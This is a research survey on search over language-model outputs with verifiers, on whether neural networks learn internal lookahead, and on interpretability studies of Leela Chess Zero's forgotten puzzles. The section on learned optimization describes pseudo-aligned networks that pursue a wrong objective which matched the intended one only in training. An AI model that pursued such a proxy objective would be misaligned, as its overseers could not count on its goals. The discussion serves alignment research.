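On GSM8K, beam search guided by a process reward model beat plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by an outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

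The next table shows how many percentage points beam search leads by for DeepSeekMath on MATH, whose problems are rated from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. The models in the last row were trained only on levels 1 to 4.

| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
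| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search with one solution helped most on moderately difficult problems, as Snell and colleagues had found in 2024. With 32 solutions, search did the most harm on the harder problems, where a method for finding rare solutions should be most useful.

Part of beam search's early lead came from doing more work, since it generated eight candidates per step for every solution it kept. At 32 solutions it was behind plain sampling, even though it was still generating roughly eight times as many steps.

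To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang had the language model finish partial solutions several times to see which ones could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the language model had written usable partial solutions, but the value model had ranked them too low to keep. These failures were most common when few candidates were usable.

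Coverage overstates the performance of plain sampling, though, because it counts a correct solution even if the program couldn't have picked it out. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the program's chosen answer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-n with eight solutions got 72.7%, the better version of beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches used much more computation. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so better selection would have raised best-of-n's accuracy.

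Joo and Klabjan tested a smaller Qwen model on MATH-500 at two budgets. At a budget of 16, step-level search scored 72.4% and best-of-n scored 75.2%. At 64, they scored 76.6% and 76.8%. So search doesn't always fall further behind as the budget grows when the methods are judged by the answer they choose.

The quality of the verifier makes a large difference. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) widened the beam from one to four, the largest width their resources allowed, on 5,975 questions. When candidates were scored by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, Llama's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Those falls are only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the results. With a process reward model, all three improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

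Their theory assumes one correct candidate whose true quality is Δ higher than that of the others, and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The number of candidates worth scoring is then roughly

$$
\hat n=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)
$$

This gives about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ, and about 91 when it is three times σ. With more candidates than that, the best wrong candidate is expected to score higher than the correct one. But the highest-scoring candidate is still more likely to be correct than one chosen at random, so independent errors can't make the search worse than a single sample. That happens only if the verifier systematically scores wrong answers higher than correct ones, for example because they are more fluent.

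### Relying less on the verifier

Yu, Li and Wang tried choosing partial solutions at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. In their most random setting, the share of selection steps that kept a usable partial solution rose by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and by 11.2 on level 5 problems that were not in the training data.

They also had the model finish each partial solution once and used the verifier's score for the finished version to rate the partial one. This resembles quiescence search, which also continues to a position that is easier to evaluate. The gains were 1.7 points on MATH and 2.5 on the unfamiliar level 5 problems. Both tests measured single selection steps, not final accuracy.

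Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, on the assumption that the verifier makes the same errors on similar ones. At a budget of 64, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.6% to 78.8% with the Qwen model, and from 66.4% to 70.2% with Phi-3.5-mini. It matched or beat every other method in 14 of the 16 settings tested. They also report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary step-level search, but small changes on two sets of 30 very hard problems inflate these averages.

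Uncertainty-aware search considers how sure the verifier is of each score. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that this was ineffective on MATH, where the verifier performed poorly. A verifier can also be confident about a wrong score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes backtracking instead, which would let a search recover from a bad early choice.

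Making the verifier's task easier may help more. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks difficult web-research questions into smaller ones and checks each answer against evidence. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16 and was still improving. Methods that gave each answer a single overall score levelled off or improved slowly.

### When the checker is exact

Some tasks have a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*. If the program picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar's formula for its chance of success after *N* samples is

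$$
S_N=\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr),\qquad a=\tau p,\quad s=\tau p+f(1-p)
$$

As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table uses a model that is right 10% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers.

| Samples | Success if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Success if it accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 51% | 61% |
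| 100 | 67% | over 99.9% |

The imperfect checker limits the success rate to two thirds, however many samples the model writes. An exact checker removes this limit, as long as the model sometimes writes a correct answer and the checker sometimes accepts it.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists proof assistants, answer keys and test suites as checkers of this kind, but notes that most tasks have none. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. It removes the selection problem for proofs if the formal statement expresses what people meant to prove. Test suites are weaker because wrong code can pass them, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes. With few samples, this may hardly matter. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most their average rate times the number of samples,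 *N*. A test suite that passes one wrong program in 1,000 therefore lowers the success rate by at most 1 percentage point over ten samples.

Even when an exact checker tests finished solutions, a learned verifier that prunes unfinished ones may discard the line that would have led to a proof. The search then returns no answer rather than a wrong one. With an exact checker, the success rate equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, so the results of Yu, Li and Wang suggest that plain sampling can be the better choice once the budget is large enough.

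More sampling also does little for problems that the model almost never solves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in Iyengar's MATH data 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

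## Why a trained network's internal lookahead might fail in the same ways

In the cases so far, people wrote the search, and training supplied at most the evaluator and the policy. A neural network might also learn to look ahead within its own computation, without a separate search program. This internal lookahead might have the same weaknesses, depending on what kind of search, if any, training produces.

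### What it means for a network to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Learned optimization occurs when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

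Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the network's objective may be the wrong one. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network that looks for red things would plan a good route to a red object instead of a door. They call such a network pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the intended one on the training data but not everywhere.

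As an example of a network that searches, they point to TreeQN, in which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) built a small planning tree into a network and trained all of it together. There the designers put the search in. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training might produce one by itself. Suppose training supplies *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the range of possible policies. Building a search that adds *x* bits in any situation costs *f(x)* of them, and the rest go into tuning the network for *N* different situations. Each situation then gets

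$$
x+\frac{P-f(x)}{N}
$$

bits. If *P* is 10,000 and a 10-bit search costs 2,000, then with 100 situations the network does better without the search (100 bits against 90). With 1,000 situations it does better with it (18 against 10). Games such as chess and Go have an enormous variety of positions, so they should favour search.

Training may produce a mixture of search and heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a network to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on heuristics from years of play, perhaps with a few steps of calculation. On this view, a network would have a messy collection of heuristics with some search-like abilities, and no separate module that runs a tidy tree search.

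### Why an internal search would have a horizon

A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore concludes that a single pass would struggle with a search whose length depends on the problem. A language model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because it runs another pass for each new word.

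The number of layers doesn't translate directly into plies. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied networks that look for a path through a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links. They proved that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of at least 3, can look ahead

$$
L=1+2^{k-3}
$$

steps. That is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The reach grows so quickly because each extra layer joins shorter paths into longer ones. If B is four steps from A and C is four steps from B, one more layer is enough to find that C is within eight steps of A. This works because any path to the goal will do. In chess a winning line has to work against every reply, so the same shortcut may not be available.

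Training may not find the computation that the proof shows is possible. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used graphs with several equally long branches leading out from a centre, and asked for the first step towards a point at the end of one branch. Each network was trained on one depth at a time and given only the final answer. A small eight-layer transformer learned to solve problems up to three steps deep, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not train, reached seven. When the models learned to write out the steps, they solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates.

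Including easier examples in training can help a transformer search deeper. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on an even mix of search depths up to 12. It handled those almost perfectly and also managed depths 13 and 14, but nothing deeper. The horizon of an internal search therefore depends on the training data as well as the number of layers.

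Unless an internal line of play reaches a decisive result, the network must estimate how good the line's last position is. It learns to do this in training, so its estimates can have blind spots like KataGo's. The network must also learn what each move does, whereas a chess engine gets this from the rules.

### Planning further with an inaccurate model

Errors in a learned model of the world can make a shorter planning horizon better. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates from data where each action leads and then plans as if the estimates were correct. The agent multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is the discount factor. Its planning horizon is *H* = 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps.

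They proved an upper limit on how much worse the agent's policy can be than the best one. In terms of *H*, it is

$$
R_{\max}(H_{\text{true}}-H)+2R_{\max}H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_H|}{\delta}}
$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_H|$ is the number of policies that could be best at horizon *H*, depending on where the actions lead. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

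The first term, the loss from neglecting later rewards, disappears when the agent plans to the true horizon. The second, the loss from relying on the inaccurate model, grows with the square of the horizon. A longer horizon also gives the agent more policies to choose from, which makes it more likely that one of them looks good only because of errors in the model. More data reduces this second loss.

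In the following invented example, the largest reward is 1, the true horizon is 100, and twice the square root is set to 0.02. Four times as much data would halve that last value.

| Planning horizon | Cost of neglecting later rewards | Cost of model errors | Total | Total with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 91 |
| 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
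| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The best horizon is 25 steps with the original data and 50 with the larger set. But no policy could lose more than 100 here, so a limit of 87.5 barely constrains the actual loss. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, also call the 2015 result loose, because it doesn't account for the structure of the problem. Their analysis also supports shorter horizons, especially when the agent can't see everything that matters.

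The experiments are better evidence than the formula. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with a true horizon of 100 steps. On average, the best planning horizon was well below 100 and grew with the amount of data. They also ran UCT with an exact simulator. An intermediate search depth always scored best, and that depth was greater with 100,000 simulations than with 5,000. So even with perfect rules, looking further ahead can hurt when the search has too few samples to evaluate the deeper states reliably.

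An internal search would have a learned model and a small computing budget, so both results are relevant. However, Jiang and colleagues' agent doesn't adjust for its model's errors, whereas a network might learn where to stop searching. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that learns how much its model's errors build up around each state and sets the planning horizon to match. If training does something similar inside a network, a short horizon may be the best way to use an imperfect model.

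### Reasons to expect something different

The co-training objection is that training adjusts a network's lookahead and evaluator together, so failures that are common in training should disappear. If the lookahead often led to bad moves, training would change it, improve the evaluator or make the output depend less on either. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, draws on the same idea and searches with a learned model instead of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained the model to predict only what the search needs: rewards, values and policies. They reasoned that the system could then develop whatever internal rules made its planning most accurate.

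*Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) shows what can happen without joint training. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues added a tree search with an exact simulator to Atari agents that had learned to play without search. Scores often fell, sometimes to the level of random play. In one Breakout position, the ball was dropping and the agent correctly preferred to move left. A one-step search moved right, because the agent had rarely seen the positions after that move and overrated them. Subtracting the expected bias often more than doubled the original agents' scores, and agents that trained with the search from the start also improved.

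Joint training doesn't completely remove the problem. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on Breakout and two simple control tasks. MuZero's predictions were accurate a few steps ahead, but got worse further ahead and for actions it seldom took. Without the policy's guidance, the search failed completely in two of the three tasks. The policy normally keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. MuZero's search is still an external program, so this is only indirect evidence about internal lookahead. But it suggests that the co-training objection holds for familiar situations and is much weaker for rare ones, such as KataGo's rings.

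A second objection is that an internal search may have no leaves or evaluator. Saparov and colleagues found that their transformer works on every point of the graph at once. Each layer extends the set of points identified as reachable from each starting point, until one of these sets contains the goal. This process has a limited reach, but it doesn't estimate the value of a position at the end of a line, so there is no estimate for a blind spot to distort. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, add that a network might search through threats or other constraints instead of moves. They also note that a transformer can't reuse one layer's weights in another, so it would have to relearn an evaluator wherever it needed one.

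Training may also not favour search at all. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that people like search programs because they are short, while training selects for the best performance within a fixed amount of computation. Every candidate plan uses computation that could have gone into better heuristics. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that search means general problem-solving, which can use heuristics that work across many problems and needn't list many candidates. Much of this disagreement is about the word "search". If Wentworth's kind of search divides a problem into parts and solves them without comparing many scores, there is less reason to expect it to select overrated plans.

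In the discussion below the post, its author says that AlphaZero's policy network learns to imitate the results of a search, so it might generalise badly in similar ways even if it doesn't search. A network trained this way could therefore reproduce the search program's horizon errors.

### Four signs to look for

If internal lookahead fails like an external search, its errors should be concentrated in problems that need more steps than the network can manage. To test this, researchers have to vary the depth without also making the problems larger or less familiar. Xu and colleagues found that models failed on small, deep graphs but easily solved larger, shallower ones. When they tested models beyond the depth used in training, many wrong answers were points further along the correct branch. This was true of 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors, which suggests that it had worked back from the goal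 and stopped too early. Such errors show a limit on ability. They neither support nor rule out the worry about a flawed objective, since a network with such an objective, such as looking for red things, would also have a limited reach.

Another sign would be that extra internal steps make the answer worse. Researchers can test this in networks that repeat part of their computation, such as a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, or networks that set their own number of steps. The extra steps might simply take the network beyond anything it did in training, or they might lead it to plans that its evaluator overrates, as happens when a program picks the highest-scoring of too many answers from a language model. In the second case, the network's estimate of its plan should rise while the real result gets worse. Even this wouldn't show that the network's objective is flawed, because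 random errors in estimating the right objective can also produce overrated plans.

Researchers can also put an ordinary search program around the network. A few extra plies should correct an error caused by limited reach, but an error caused by a blind spot should survive much more search. Hallak and colleagues' results show that the added search can cause new errors, so a fair test also needs a second, more reliable evaluator. An error that survives search is the easiest of the four signs to mistake for a flawed objective, because a flawed objective would also lead the network to keep making the same choice. The difference should appear across many situations, as the network in the maze would keep heading for red objects, whereas KataGo's mistakes about rings show no evident pursuit of a goal other than winning.

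The last sign is a correct line that the network computes but doesn't play, as researchers have reported in Leela Chess Zero. Finding one requires evidence from inside the network, and NicholasKees and janus warn that a tool for reading a network's activity may detect something that merely accompanies the feature of interest. Researchers therefore also need to change that activity and see whether the output changes. Such a line would show that the network had looked far enough ahead and that something else determined the move. That could be a different objective or a heuristic that was usually right in training. The unplayed line would also count against the simplest picture of a learned optimizer, in which the network follows the plan with the highest score.

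## Leela Chess Zero, whose network looks ahead and then overrides the result

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, but its network also plays well without search. In that case, the network processes the position once, and the program plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether one Leela network plays well without search by using only rules of thumb or also by working out future moves internally.

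That network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each word. Every layer updates all 64 lists, and its 24 attention heads carry information between squares. After the last layer, the policy output scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The network learned to imitate the visit counts from searches that used an earlier Leela network. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached a rating above 2,600 in faster games on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

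### Future moves inside the network

Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about a future move at the square where the piece will land. To test this on positions where looking ahead matters, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept those that this network solves but a much weaker one does not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was only one continuation to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. The network receives only the starting position, so any trace of the rook's move at ply 3 must come from its own computation.

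The first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move stopped working but the weaker network hardly reacted. They ran the network on both positions, then reran it on the original with the activations at one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. A large drop means the square held information that the network needed.

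In layer 10, replacing the numbers at the landing square of ply 3 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of ply 1, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The second test examined an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of ply 3 back to that of ply 1. A single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, controls this connection. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

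Other heads connect squares that are one move apart for a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and suspected that the network uses them to work out what a piece could do from its new square. When they stopped the heads for the piece that moves at ply 3 from carrying information away from its landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

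The third test used a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. After layer 12, the probe identified the square a piece moves to on ply 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Unlike the probe, the first two tests changed the network's activity and altered its choice of move.

In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. The results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares were the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece. Before the selection, they were the same in 47% of puzzles.

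The network's algorithm also remains unknown. As Jenner explained to Filan, the network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a way to prepare it, or consider its possible moves and look for a good follow-up to each.

### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same tests to longer puzzles, including about 2,200 with seven plies. The further away a move was, the less accurately a probe could identify it. Accuracy for ply 7 was low, though higher than with random weights, and Cruz concludes that seven plies is close to the network's limit.

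The layer-12 head also carries information back from plies 5 and 7. Its activity depends more on the pattern of squares than on how far ahead the move is. Ply 5 had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that moved at ply 3, and almost none when the ply 5 move captured the piece that had just moved.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square where the third ply of one line lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. Jenner told Filan about a similar, informal test on a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmating sequence. The network's evaluation stayed high when one way was blocked but dropped when both were.

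This suggests that the network compares lines in some way, but not that it builds a search tree and evaluates the leaves. Cruz says the results don't show whether the network is really planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move from every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles where the network fails, whereas Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that it solves. The paper adapts the logit lens, a method for seeing what a language model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer.

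The method works because each layer adds its results to the numbers already stored at each square. The complication is that this network also rescales the numbers after every addition, and the policy output expects rescaled numbers. To read a move from a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues therefore follow three steps:

1. Run the network normally up to that layer.
2. Set everything that later layers would add to zero, but keep their rescaling.
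3. Pass the result to the unchanged policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move.

Some other versions of the method train a translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. This training would have tended to hide the disagreements between layers that the researchers wanted to find.

They then had the policies from different layers play one another. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

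| Last layer included | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

These ratings may understate how much the earlier layers have computed, since the policy output was trained on only the last layer's output. Even so, the final layers clearly make the network much stronger.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

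On some puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen.

| Last layer included | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
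| 14 (full network) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The full network retreats the queen and ends up in a lost position. The 45.7% at layer 0 probably reflects a simple preference for captures, so an early layer can rank the right move first without looking ahead.

To study such cases, Sandmann and colleagues selected hard puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, but also required the full network to find the player's later moves after the correct first move had been played. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The selection favours difficult tactics, so forgotten puzzles are less common in general. Their results for a broader set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles imply that about 450 were forgotten, roughly two fifths of those the full network failed to solve.

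Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and the correct first move is usually a check, a capture or both. The network instead plays a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two, which take only three plies.

### Testing look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the puzzles the network failed to solve, to check whether look-ahead still worked there. They found much the same patterns as in the solved puzzles, although interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the landing square of ply 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In the queen example, cutting the one connection in the layer-12 head reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

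This shows that the network represents the winning continuation and that this representation affects the output, but it does not show that the earlier layer found the correct move by looking ahead. The researchers tested this further in 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the same connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting a similar connection in another head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

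These are minimum figures, because the information may also travel by other routes. But the network may have found many of the other solutions with simpler heuristics.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still has the right answer after the last layer's attention step and loses it only in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

### The shift towards safe moves

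The network's preference for quiet moves suggested that it had learned a general bias towards safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. Four of them concern the safety of each king and the threats that each side is making. If *c(s)* is the value of one term in position *s*, and a layer gives move *m* the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for that term is

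$$
\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr)
$$

where $s_m$ is the position after the move. A layer that favours moves protecting its own king therefore gets a positive score for king safety. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, early and middle layers tended to favour threats and attacks on the opposing king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

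To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers changed the network's activity while it was running. They calculated which direction of change would most increase the full network's preference for a given term, averaged over ordinary game positions. Then they added or subtracted some of that direction at every square:

$$
h'=h+\alpha\,\overline{\lVert h\rVert}\,v
$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers at a square, $\overline{\lVert h\rVert}$ is the average size of such a list in that layer, *v* is the direction, and α sets the strength. The best setting, α = −0.5 in layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats.

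They chose this setting on the broader set of 10,000 puzzles, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles outside that set. The network now solved 71.7% of them. On the broader set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Changes in random directions helped much less.

These results are good evidence that a bias towards safety contributes to the failures, but steering does more than undo an override, because it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions nearly always start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any change that favours such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this and found that three of the four safety terms worked better than their link with such moves would predict. The fourth, the safety of the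 network's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

Their explanation has other limits. They ran the causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks. Stockfish's terms are handwritten substitutes for whatever the network represents, and the researchers measured them only one move ahead. They also don't know exactly how the last layer produces the bias.

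A case from a larger Leela network is consistent with their account. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where White can checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a safer pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces the lower probability of the mating move to features that put too much weight on defence around one of White's pawns. This is only one position, but finding a mate in one takes hardly any look-ahead.

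### What search would have taught the network

Leela's policy learns to match the results of search, so training might have taught it to avoid these moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by searching every forgotten puzzle with the kind of search used in training. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

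The fault is therefore in how the network generalises, not in what training rewarded. Safe moves are good in most games, and the network seems to prefer them even in the rare positions where they lose. This explanation doesn't require the network to have a flawed objective of its own, of the kind discussed in the previous section.

The training loss also suggests why the last layer's bias survives. Compared with the policy from layer 13, the full network's average loss is about 0.50 lower on the solved puzzles and 0.51 higher on the forgotten ones. The layer 13 policy would therefore have the lower loss overall only if positions like the forgotten puzzles were at least about as common as positions like the solved ones. A better last layer might do well on both, but if the forgotten kind is rare, it would reduce the training loss only slightly.

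Adding ordinary tree search fixes nearly all the failures. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with a version that took its priors from layer 13 but kept the full network's value estimates. The table shows how many forgotten puzzles each version solved with a given number of nodes (roughly, positions searched).

| Nodes | Priors from the full network | Priors from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
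| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer lowers the correct move's prior, so these solutions take more search to find. Low priors also lead KataGo's search to neglect some moves, but the effect is much milder here, since the median prior is still 16%. The last layer helps on the puzzles that the full network already solves. Without search, the layer-13 policy gets only 76.7% of them right, though this rises to 98.6% with eight nodes.

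Search works so well because the value output reflects the win once the correct move has been played. It rates the position after that move above the position after the network's own choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. Its average estimate of the winning chance rises from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it.

### A learned preference, not a horizon effect

That jump after a single ply might look like a horizon error, but the low estimate before the move has another explanation. The value output learns from the results of games, so its estimate should depend on how the player is likely to continue. If the network chose moves at random according to its own policy, its winning chance would be

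$$
\hat V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)
$$

where $V(s_m)$ is the estimated chance of winning after move *m*. For the forgotten puzzles this averages 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The solution accounts for more than half of that total, even though the policy gives it a probability of only 16.9% on average, because most of the other moves seldom lead to a win. The value output is low largely because the policy seldom plays the winning move.

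Many of the forgotten puzzles are also mates in two, within the distance this network can look ahead, and an earlier layer had already ranked the right move first. The failure is closer to a blind spot, because the policy systematically underrates a certain kind of move. Unlike KataGo's misjudgement of rings, the failure usually disappears after a few dozen nodes of search.

The last layer improves the network's play overall. The full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than the policy from layer 13, so it would be expected to score about 97% against it. Steering might also reduce playing strength, but Sandmann and colleagues measured its effect only on puzzles, not on games.

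Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, retrained a newer Leela network to play without search. A version trained only on puzzles improved most in tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Their main method trained the network through self-play, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. It raised accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% without weakening the network's play.

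In 71% of the original network's failures, the solution was its second choice. Retraining mostly recovered such near misses, and none of the puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability of less than about 5%. Miłosz and colleagues suspect that the last layers override the correct move in this network too, but they didn't trace the failures through its layers.

### Puzzles that need more depth

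There is much less evidence about what happens when a puzzle needs more look-ahead than the network can manage. Jenner and colleagues and Cruz mainly tested puzzles that the network solves, so their results can't show how it fails beyond its limit. A weak trace of ply 7 also doesn't prove that the network can't solve longer puzzles, because the network may pick a good first move without working out the whole line.

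Miłosz and colleagues' results suggest that longer mates are harder. The original network's accuracy was 77% on mates in four, which take seven plies, compared with 93.9% on the mixed puzzles. Retraining raised accuracy on mates in four to 81% without adding layers, so a fixed limit on depth can't explain all of the failures.

When Miłosz and colleagues retrained the network through self-play without a penalty to keep its choices varied, it became more likely to find short mates, but its probability of producing the full solution to a mate in five fell to 7% of the original value. A longer solution also gives the network more moves to get wrong, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead depth.

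A clearer test would use positions like Berliner's doomed bishop, where the network can't save a piece but can delay its loss by giving up pawns. If the network sacrificed pawns only when doing so pushed the loss beyond the plies it represents, that would be good evidence of an internal horizon effect. None of these studies ran this test.

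## A Sokoban-playing recurrent network that plans before it moves

The Leela network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend longer computing on a position unless researchers add an outside search. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its results forward, so it can keep computing before it acts. Researchers have studied the internals of one such network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in unusual detail.

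### A puzzle with moves that can't be undone

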